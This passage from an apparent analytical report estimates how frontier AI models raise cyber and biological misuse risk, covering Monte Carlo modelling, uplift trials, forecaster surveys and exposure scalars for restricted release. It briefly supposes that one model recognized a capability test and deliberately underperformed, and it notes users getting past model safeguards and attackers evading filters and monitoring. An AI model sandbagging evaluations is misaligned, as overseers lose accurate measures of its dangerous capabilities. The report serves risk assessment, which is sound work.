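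The added harm is proportional to the baseline, so it ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion across the baseline's 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline includes $100 billion of spending on prevention, which isn't damage from successful attacks. Removing it would lower the central estimate of added harm to about $54 billion.

### Gross harm or net harm

The $67.9 billion is gross harm, which counts the model's help to attackers but not its help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues test this by assuming that defensive AI cancels part of the added harm in tiers 1 and 2, where they think it is most mature. They say this assumption is their own judgement, unsupported by measurement. The middle column of the table gives their results, and the other two columns scale them to the ends of the baseline interval.

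| Share of added harm in tiers 1 and 2 that defence cancels | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| 25% | $11.1 billion | $55.5 billion | $111.0 billion |
| 50% | $8.6 billion | $43.1 billion | $86.1 billion |
| 75% | $6.1 billion | $30.7 billion | $61.3 billion |
| All | $3.6 billion | $18.2 billion | $36.5 billion |

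Even in the last row, the added harm stays above $1 billion a year, which Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. They conclude that the harm from public access would exceed this figure whatever defenders do about common crime, and that only a defence against tier 3 intrusions could change this.

But the allowance for defence applies only to the added harm. A better spam filter also stops phishing emails that criminals would have sent without the model. Tiers 1 and 2 cause $260 billion of harm in the baseline and almost $310 billion with the model. If defensive AI stopped 16% of all attacks that would otherwise succeed in those tiers, it would cancel the $49.65 billion of harm the model adds there. At 22%, it would cancel the $67.9 billion added across all tiers, and the model's net effect would be zero. If existing attackers also became more successful, defence would have to stop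 about 31% of successful attacks in Tiers 1 and 2 to cancel the added harm there. These percentages are not forecasts, but they show that a fairly modest defensive gain could make the model reduce harm overall.

Researchers disagree about whether to expect such a gain. Murray and colleagues left defence out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect could be beneficial, since security companies also have strong commercial reasons to use AI, but they say more data and modelling are needed to confirm this. Total harm could also fall while losses grow for the hospitals and small businesses that Lukosiute and colleagues expect to benefit least. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) examines how AI changes each of seven steps of an attack, does the same for defence, and then predicts which side will benefit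 more.

An analyst should report the gross harm and the defensive gain separately. Someone deciding whether to release a model publicly also needs to know how much of the gain depends on public release. If a company could achieve most of the gain by giving the model only to security firms, subtracting that gain from the harm of a public release would make the release look safer than it is.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

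The tests so far change one or two inputs and keep the rest fixed, but all the inputs are uncertain. Monte Carlo simulation varies them all at once. It runs the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from its range of plausible values. The results show how likely different amounts of harm are, given those ranges.

Murray and colleagues do this in their cyber models:

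1. Each specialist gives a most likely value for each input, together with a low and a high value.
2. The team fits a curve to those three numbers, so that values near the most likely one come up more often. The curves for success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%.
3. The computer picks one specialist at random and draws a value for every input from that person's curves.
4. It multiplies the values together and records the harm.
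5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until the spread of results is clear.

Drawing all the values from one specialist at a time preserves connections between that person's estimates that mixing values from different specialists would lose. For example, someone who expects AI to bring in many new attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage.

Multiplying the most likely values can understate the average. In their ransomware baseline, Murray and colleagues estimate that 10 relevant gangs are active (range 1 to 40) and that each makes 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). These most likely values multiply to 2,000 attempts a year. Both ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it, so the averages are higher. If the ends of the ranges are treated as hard limits, a standard formula gives averages of about 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts per gang, or about 3,100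 attempts a year in total.

In the one scenario that human experts assessed, the average increase in risk from AI was higher than in over three-quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very high results pulled it up. In almost every scenario, the results spread out further as AI became more capable.

A range that is too narrow can also lower the average. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell slightly when attackers used the best AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of language models in place of specialists. The models predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the highest values. The fall is weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful, and it contrasts with the $12 billion that Anterola and colleagues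 attribute to a later model on the large-firm ransomware pathway.

Anterola and colleagues used a single value for each input and left simulation for later work. They calculated results for three baselines, which shows how the result changes with that input but not how likely each result is. Some uncertainty was also already missing from their inputs. They put the chance of gaining administrator rights at 70%. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues also give 70% as the most likely value for this stage, but with a range of 25% to 90% and a warning that the source material is weak.

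A simplified version of the missing step shows how much difference it could make. Suppose the baseline has a 90% chance of lying between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and the percentage increase due to the model has a 90% chance of lying between a third of the published 13.6% and three times that figure. The second range is invented. If the two errors are independent and each input is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, the added harm has a 90% chance of lying between about $9 billion and $211 billion, with a median of about $43 billion and an average of about $69 billion. The average is close to the published total, but that total alone doesn't show how wide the range is.

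A simulation reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst puts into it. If the model left out existing attackers, running it a million times would still omit their $96.5 billion. The analyst could run the model with and without existing attackers and report both results, or give each version a probability. All ten pathways also share some inputs, such as the estimate of worldwide crime. If the simulation drew a separate error in that estimate for each pathway, the errors would partly cancel and the total would look more certain than it is.

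*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little specific guidance on how to present AI risk estimates so that decision-makers can use them and still see the uncertainty. It warns against settling too early on a simplified score. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which can be estimated from a simulation but not from a single total.

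### Looking for the rise in real losses

The estimate predicts that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would raise worldwide cybercrime damage by about 14%. This prediction cannot yet be tested directly, because there are no full-year loss figures for 2026 and the 2025 figures cover a period before the model appeared.

The $49.9 billion estimate for a model that never completes the range is easier to compare with past data, because the public could already use such models in 2025. If they had added that much to a $500 billion baseline, AI would have caused about 9% of all losses. In the FBI's 2025 figures, investment frauds whose victims mentioned AI made up about 3% of reported losses. The comparison is very rough, because the 3% covers only one type of fraud and victims who noticed AI, while the $500 billion baseline already includes some AI-assisted crime.

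The 26% rise in losses reported to the FBI between 2024 and 2025 is larger than the estimate predicts, but a change in reporting alone could explain it. Ransomware crime can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to a new model. According to sources that Murray and colleagues collected, the number of active ransomware groups rose by 40% from 2023 to 2024. Police disrupted LockBit, one of the biggest groups, in February 2024, and the average payment to criminals who used its software fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. An AI effect of 14% would be hard to detect among changes this large.

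Documented attacks are a different kind of evidence. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker gave tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and let them work out the steps. The attack compromised about 400 million tax, voter and other records. The article also describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organizations worldwide. One AI agent divided the work among other agents, and together they found more than a dozen unknown flaws in network equipment in a month.

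These cases show that criminals and other hackers are using AI for serious intrusions, but they are far too few to confirm the total. The estimate implies 4,500 extra successful attacks on large firms each year and nearly two million extra successful phishing attacks. Public reports would miss most of these even if they happened, because ordinary phishing cases rarely get written up and AI companies can report only the misuse they detect. The reports also put no dollar value on the damage, so it can't be added up and compared with $67.9 billion.

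They are more informative about tier 4. The table assumes 125 extra attempts a year to attack well-defended organizations through unknown flaws, about one of which succeeds. A single group targeting about 50 organizations would account for 40% of those attempts, if its attacks belong on that pathway. The success rate could still be right, since an organization can be targeted without being breached. But the number of extra attempts looks low, and at $50 million per success, a few more breaches would push the harm above the $0.06 billion in that row.

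Comparing types of crime would be a better test than watching the total. In the published calculation, phishing grows the most, by 24%, and ransomware against small firms grows by 15%. If existing attackers benefit too, ransomware against small firms grows the most, by 65%, and phishing grows by 44%. A general change in how many victims report would affect both crimes, so it would distort the comparison less than it distorts the total. Police action against ransomware gangs or better email filters would still distort the comparison. To separate those effects from the effect of AI, researchers would need regular surveys that count attempts, successes and losses for each crime, along with evidence of which attackers used a model.

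## Estimating biological uplift without a record of attacks

Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to survey victims and count losses, but terrorists have used biological weapons so rarely that there is almost no comparable data. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI cites a review that found nine deaths from such attacks between 1970 and 2019. The deadliest case, a series of letters posted in the United States in 2001, killed five people. Righetti estimates the expected harm from just one kind of attack at about 2,000 deaths a year before any further help from AI, roughly 10,000 times the historical rate. Almost all of that expected harm comes from the chance that a group of one to five people deliberately starts an epidemic, which has never happened.

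The two figures are compatible. Fifty years without such an epidemic make a yearly chance above about 6% unlikely, but they are consistent with any smaller chance. Righetti's baseline is 0.15% a year, which implies an average wait of more than 600 years.

Anterola and colleagues could give a total for cyber attacks but not for biological ones, because there are no outcomes to check the biological estimates against. In cyber, an analyst can compare the assumed number of ransomware attacks with a count of victims and find that it is too high. In biology, the number of sophisticated attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a complete large-scale attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Specialists can still give estimates with ranges, and careful questioning can make those estimates more consistent, but it can't establish whether they are accurate.

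It is uncertain why biological attacks are so rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year. Perhaps hardly anyone with the skill wants to commit mass murder, or perhaps the people who want to can't do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but it failed several times to make biological weapons and turned to a chemical one. A model that teaches skill could add a great deal of harm if skill is the main obstacle, but much less if motive is.

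### The bottleneck argument

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, which in general terms are planning, acquisition, enhancement, preparation, delivery and evasion. Planning is mostly a matter of information. Several later stages depend on physical resources or on tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that people learn by practice and by watching others. (The list needs some tidying before anyone attaches numbers to it. Screening by suppliers appears as an obstacle under both acquisition and evasion, so an analyst could easily count it twice.)

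In such a chain, a chatbot's advice can matter even if the physical stages remain hard, although people often conclude otherwise. Suppose an attack has three necessary stages, which attackers pass 40%, 5% and 10% of the time, so that the whole attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. If a model doubles the chance of passing the easy planning stage, from 40% to 80%, the attack succeeds 0.4% of the time. Doubling the chance of passing the hard laboratory stage instead, from 5% to 10%, has the same effect.

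The hard stage matters for other reasons. It keeps the absolute chance of success low, since even perfect planning would raise it only to 0.5%. It also leaves more room for improvement, since help in the laboratory could multiply the overall chance by up to 20, compared with 2.5 for help with planning. Expected harm can still be high when the absolute chance is low. If one person tries each year and a success would kill a million people, raising the chance from 0.2% to 0.4% adds 2,000 expected deaths a year.

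Anterola and colleagues report that models now do so well on tests of planning knowledge that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. A company's next model therefore probably adds little at the planning stage, but the gain compared with a world without AI may still be large. If novices used to pass the planning stage 10% of the time and now pass it 90% of the time with any current model, AI has made the whole attack nine times as likely to succeed.

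The bottleneck argument is stronger when it considers who receives the help. If the people who needed help with planning pass the laboratory stage just 1% of the time, the attack succeeds 0.24% of the time instead of 0.4%. If they can't pass it at all, the help adds nothing. So the argument depends on how skill is distributed among would-be attackers, which is hard to measure.

The specialists Righetti interviewed described several imperfect layers of defence, each of which stops some attempts. They mostly rejected the idea that one obstacle is decisive. Removing one layer raises the risk by an amount that depends on the others, and removing two can raise it by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

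### Different tools lower different barriers

Language models mainly lower the information barrier. They gather scattered knowledge, explain it and help a user work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are more specialized models that predict things like the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation. They could help a skilled team design something new, so they matter more for how severe an attack could be. Laboratory automation uses robots to carry out the work, which lowers the barrier of manual skill.

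At present, these tools help different people. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database of predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein tool, and struggled to interpret the results. A novice would get little from such a tool alone. But researchers expect AI agents to run the specialized tools for users and explain the output in plain language, so the barrier would again be access to information rather than expertise.

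Anterola and colleagues collect signs that the hands-on barriers are weakening too. One system connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots to assist with laboratory work in real time. Another took a project from computer design to laboratory-tested molecules. Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that language models can already guide people through work that specialists thought required a mentor. None of this demonstrates a complete weapon, but it means that an estimate of the physical stages will go out of date quickly.

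### Measuring people with and without AI

Biology has several uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. The cyber estimates had no such trials to draw on. Researchers at RAND published an early one in 2024. Small teams wrote plans for a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and the researchers compared how viable the plans were. Anthropic has also run trials before releasing models, scoring the written protocols that people produce with and without Claude.

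Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

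| Study | People | Measure | Result with AI relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams | Viability of a written plan | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 | Small groups | Score for a written protocol | 1.82 and 1.97 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Success at a typical laboratory task, from a statistical model | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
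| Hong and colleagues | The same 153 | Completing all three core laboratory tasks, as observed | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only the last two rows are about success at physical work, so an analyst can't put the others directly into the formula. Suppose a protocol works if it scores at least 90 out of 100 and fails otherwise, and AI raises the score of a novice's protocol from 30 to 60. The score has doubled, but the chance of success is still zero. A doubling from 45 to 90 would have turned certain failure into success.

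The RAND result is now mainly of historical interest, because far more capable models have replaced the ones the teams used. Anthropic's figures are newer but uncertain. Anthropic had chosen a factor of two as a warning sign, and Opus 4.5 came just short of it. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the figures had no intervals, so 1.82, 1.97 and 2 may be impossible to tell apart. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The difference could be due to chance, or Opus 4.6 may have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed.

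Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Four of their task sets also had results from experts using only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, and everyone knew which condition they were in. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

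The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology, one leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists. Later models scored about 52%, while experts averaged about 22%. This gap partly reflects the scoring, because a question counts as correct only if the answer identifies every true statement on a list of four to ten. If errors are independent, someone who judges 80% of statements correctly would get about 21% of seven-statement questions right, and someone who judges 91% correctly would get about 52%. A moderate advantage on each statement can therefore produce a very large gap in test scores. SecureBio, which helped create the test, says in its *2025 in Review* that the link between such scores and real-world risk is an open question.

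### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, three of them core, that together model the process of making a virus. The organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

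Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI lowering the success rate by up to about 10 percentage points or raising it by up to about 7. A very large benefit for this kind of user is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they designed after the main one. It gave the 1.42 in the table and an 86% probability that AI helped at least somewhat. Other results also favored the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It got further on average but did not finish more often, much as a model on a cyber range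 can complete more steps of an attack and still fail to finish it.

The trial was large for its field but too small given how few participants succeeded. The team had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

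Unlike real attackers, participants didn't have to find materials, build a laboratory or avoid the police. They also did the tasks separately instead of as one project, so their success rates are weak evidence of how likely a whole attack is to succeed. They were paid to keep going, and 84% met the attendance requirement. Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers willing to put in a month's work would last three months. A model that kept discouraged beginners going could add harm that a trial with paid volunteers would mostly miss.

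### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using technical language and including the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter, describe them, and then judge whether the answer is right. In the trial, models often gave wrong answers about which materials the DNA task required. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the others, but were about as likely to request the right materials.

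Some of the necessary skill is also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Poor use of the models may be another cause. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But using the models more may not be enough, since people who did so were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

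This limits what a company can conclude from a good score. The forum post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that a model that fails the tests is probably safe, but that passing doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. As models improve, fewer of them fail, so the tests provide less reassurance.

The divergence may not last. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better interfaces and more practised users could all reduce the divergence. It may also be smaller for experts, who can ask precise questions and spot mistakes.

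### What companies have reported about newer models

Companies publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anterola and colleagues summarize the cards up to April 2026. OpenAI called the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 "modest" but still treated the model as High, the lower of its biological thresholds. Anthropic reported that no plan in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The same model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a test of biological sequence design. Anthropic described this result as an early sign of the ability to help with novel weapons, necessary but not sufficient for it.

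The sequence-design result deserves attention because it concerns expert work, while most published trials concern novices. Evidence on practical laboratory advice is less consistent. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models had surpassed PhD level at troubleshooting experiments. But OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% on a test of laboratory protocols in 2026, while experts scored 54%.

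When results are unclear, companies have often acted as though a threshold had been crossed. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action". An analyst therefore can't treat the risk level a company assigns to a model as a measurement of uplift.

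### Turning a trial result into expected deaths

Righetti uses a model to estimate the risk if AI passed two tests. The model covers only attacks in which up to five people, not acting for a state or an organization, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. AI would pass the first test if a randomized trial found that it raised the share of science graduates who can make a known virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. It would pass the second if graduates using AI wrote attack plans that expert judges scored at 7 out of 9. RAND's teams scored 3.5 with the internet alone.

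The table gives Righetti's central estimates. An arrow marks a number that changes once AI has passed both tests.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share who would overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
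| People who would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the published totals can be reproduced only if the row is the share who get through. A released virus then has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths.

Multiplying these numbers gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide at baseline, each with about a 0.06% chance of causing an epidemic. With AI, attempts double to about 5.2 a year and the chance per attempt rises to about 0.22%. The yearly risk of an epidemic therefore rises sevenfold, from roughly 0.15% to 1%. Righetti's simulations, which account for uncertainty in the inputs, give 0.15% at baseline (range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with AI (0.15% to 12.75%).

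The number of attempts is probably the easiest part of this estimate to check against evidence. If 26 people or small groups per decade spend a month or more trying to make such a virus, police and intelligence agencies should know about some of them. Righetti notes that these agencies may hold private data on such attempts.

Only about a third of the sevenfold increase comes from the trial result. If AI gave science graduates the extra 10 percentage points and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise to about 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help PhDs and people without degrees, and that more people would try once they expected to succeed. These assumptions are reasonable, but no trial has tested them. The better attack plans don't change the figures in the table. Righetti assumes that the people AI brings to that stage would be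 less able than those who used to reach it, which would roughly cancel out the plans' benefit.

In Righetti's results, the obstacles interact strongly. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise. If AI could also help design a more dangerous virus, Righetti's estimate for the two-test scenario would rise from 14,000 deaths a year to about 52,000.

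The published death figures are medians from the simulation, whereas expected harm is an average. Righetti gives a median of 2,000 deaths a year at baseline (range 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with AI (1,200 to 305,000). If the results are lognormally distributed, so that ten times the median is as likely as a tenth of it, the averages are about 8,000 and 58,000. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, rather than the 12,000 found by subtracting the medians.

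Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 fell well short of the laboratory test. Using a statistical model, they estimated an uplift of 1.32 times for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If everyone in Righetti's table became 1.32 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to about 0.20%. Across the interval, it would be between 0.10% and 0.35%. This conversion is rough because it applies results from novices doing simplified tasks to every kind of attacker, but it uses a measured effect, while Righetti had to use a hypothetical one.

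### What forecasters expect

No outcomes are available, so the estimate depends heavily on whose judgement goes into it. Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to review the model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the other two surveys in the table. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* drew on 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people who did not yet know Hong and colleagues' results, and questioned 65 of them again once they did.

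| Source | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by up to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Institute's large survey, median specialist | Human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median | Human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

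The estimates cover different events. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so AI that helps terrorists would affect only part of their baseline. The 1.5% figure applies if models have gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The 0.7% figure applies if the laboratory trial is repeated and 25% of the AI group succeed, compared with 5% of the internet group.

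The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Righetti used the Institute's large survey as an input, and the Institute recommended the five superforecasters for their high-quality answers to it. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates, though some still gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap with one another's. Righetti is also a senior author on the laboratory trial. The similar medians are therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

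Forecasts of the trial are among the few such judgements that people could check. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but the true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. One trial can't establish who forecasts best, but this one is a reason not to take the baseline from subject specialists alone. People can also underestimate laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

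After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change is reasonable because the trial covers just one part of an attack. They also expected similar results if researchers repeated the trial, with a median forecast of 7% of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has recently improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions could be too low.

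### The missing measurements

No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published. The largest trial so far ended in August 2025, and system cards since then rely mostly on written tests and expert judgement. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether the gap between scores on written tests and performance in the laboratory has closed, if it had enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

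Uplift to experts may matter even more. In Righetti's baseline, trained PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one. If AI doubled the PhDs' success rate and helped nobody else, the yearly risk would rise by about 0.12 percentage points, more than twice the rise from multiplying everyone's success rate by Hong and colleagues' 1.32. But the doubling is an assumption, and Anthropic's trials don't clearly provide evidence of uplift to experts. Anterola and colleagues call them expert trials, while Zhang and colleagues describe the one for Claude 4 as a novice trial.

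Researchers have also concentrated on planning and laboratory work, and have no agreed test for the later stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues found no test specific to delivery among the indicators they reviewed. Some of the evidence about these later stages may never be public, for ethical and security reasons. As with cyber attacks, trials can't show how many more people would attempt an attack.

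Outside evaluators could do part of this work, but according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, their access to models varies by company, and the companies often decide what evaluators may test. Anterola and colleagues want specialists to estimate the uplift at every stage, with ranges and an agreed baseline, using the same method for all companies. A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on such a method. The estimates would still be judgements, but specialists could compare them across models and revise them as new trials appeared.

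## Adjusting the estimate for hosted and restricted access

The $67.9 billion estimate of added cyber harm is for a model that anyone can use through a public API, and Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial on models without the usual biological filters. But companies often filter their most capable models or limit who can use them. To allow for this, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm under public access by an exposure scalar, the ratio of harm under a given release condition to harm under public API access. A scalar of 0.1 means a tenth of the harm remains.

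### How the exposure scalar works

The scalar combines five quantities:

s = A × C × T × D + L

- A is access, the share of would-be attackers who can get an account.
- C is retained capability, the share of the model's dangerous ability that they can still use despite the filters.
- T is throughput, the amount they can do within the limits on use.
- D is detection failure, the share of misuse that the developer doesn't catch in time.
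- L is leakage, the harm that bypasses all these controls, for example after someone steals the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 10%, C is 50%, T is 40%, D is 25% and L is 0.5%. The first four multiply to 0.5%, and adding L gives a scalar of 1%, which reduces $67.9 billion to about $0.7 billion. If better monitoring halved D, the scalar would fall only to 0.75%, because the 0.5% from leakage would stay the same.

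Anterola and colleagues assign a scalar to each attacker tier, from amateurs in tier 1 to states in tier 5, and apply it to that tier's share of the harm.

| Release condition | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Added cyber harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Safety-filtered API | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
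| Trusted API | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

No measurements support these scalars. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors" and present them as targets for an audit.

Some of the assumptions look doubtful. For trusted access, the paper sets A at 0.01 in tier 1 and close to 1 in tier 5. The scalars for those tiers are 0.001 and 0.09, so filters, usage limits and monitoring must together remove about 90% of the remaining harm in both. These measures would have to work about as well against an intelligence service as against an amateur. The scalars for the filtered API also fall from tier 1 to tier 5, which implies that filters stop a larger share of the harm from states than from amateurs. A filter may recognize a request for an advanced attack more easily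 than a request for a persuasive email, but a state can also put far more effort into getting past the filter.

### The largest exposure a limit allows

The calculation can also run backwards, from a tolerable level of harm to the largest scalar that would meet it:

largest scalar = tolerable harm ÷ harm under public access

For a limit of $1 billion a year, the largest scalar is $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion, or about 1.5%, so safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the harm. For a limit of $500 million, it is about 0.7%.

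These figures depend on the estimate of public harm. Across the baseline's 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, the largest scalar for a $1 billion limit falls from 7.4% to 0.7%. If existing attackers in the lower three tiers gain as much from the model as newcomers do, public harm is about $164 billion and the largest scalar is 0.6%.

Leakage sets a minimum for the estimate because it is added to the other terms instead of multiplied by them. If leakage alone is 2%, the model still adds about $1.4 billion a year, however good the identity checks, filters and monitoring are. A company with that much leakage can't meet a $1 billion limit by improving those safeguards.

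A 1% yearly chance that someone steals the weights and spreads them freely is enough to produce 2% leakage, because Anterola and colleagues assume that published weights would cause twice the harm of public access (0.01 × 2). For a model used only inside the company to add less than $0.01 billion a year in expected harm, the yearly chance of such a theft would have to be below about one in 14,000. A thief might keep the copy private, which would reduce the harm, but the near-zero row in the table still depends on excellent security.

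Controlled access has failed before. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the weights leaked online a week later (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*). A hosted model should be harder to leak because users never receive the weights.

### Why one average can mislead

An identity check confirms who a customer is but doesn't show what they intend to do. It discourages novices because they would have to give their real names and often have no professional reason for access. A state, however, can supply real people with genuine qualifications and jobs at a genuine company, so access under the trusted API varies a hundredfold between tiers 1 and 5.

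Under the published assumptions, the trusted API removes more than 99.5% of the total harm, which gives an average scalar of about 0.47%. The average is low because amateurs and ordinary criminals account for nearly all of the harm in the calculation. The scalar for states is much higher, at 9%.

The difference matters if the model helps skilled attackers more than Anterola and colleagues assume. If the success rates of existing attackers in tiers 4 and 5 rose by a tenth, these attackers would add about $9 billion a year to expected harm under public access. Applying the average scalar would reduce this to about $40 million, while applying each tier's own scalar would reduce it to $540 million. If existing attackers in the lower tiers also benefited, the total for trusted access would be about $1.4 billion. Anterola and colleagues find that this total stays below $1 billion across their whole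 range of baselines, but it can exceed that amount if different attackers benefit from the model.

Averaging within a tier can also mislead, because skilled attackers tend to get past every control. Suppose a tenth of attackers have a 90% chance of getting past identity checks and the same chance of getting past monitoring, while everyone else has a 1% chance for each. On average, about 10% of attackers get past each control. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 1% getting past both, which would meet the 1.5% limit, but the true figure is about 8%.

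### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost

Another approach estimates how much work safeguards create for an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses this to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper considers only novices with less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

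The developer starts by hiring a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards. Specialists write harmful requests representing what an attacker would need, and the developer records how many each tester gets answered and how long it takes. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn large bonuses for success, and own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass.

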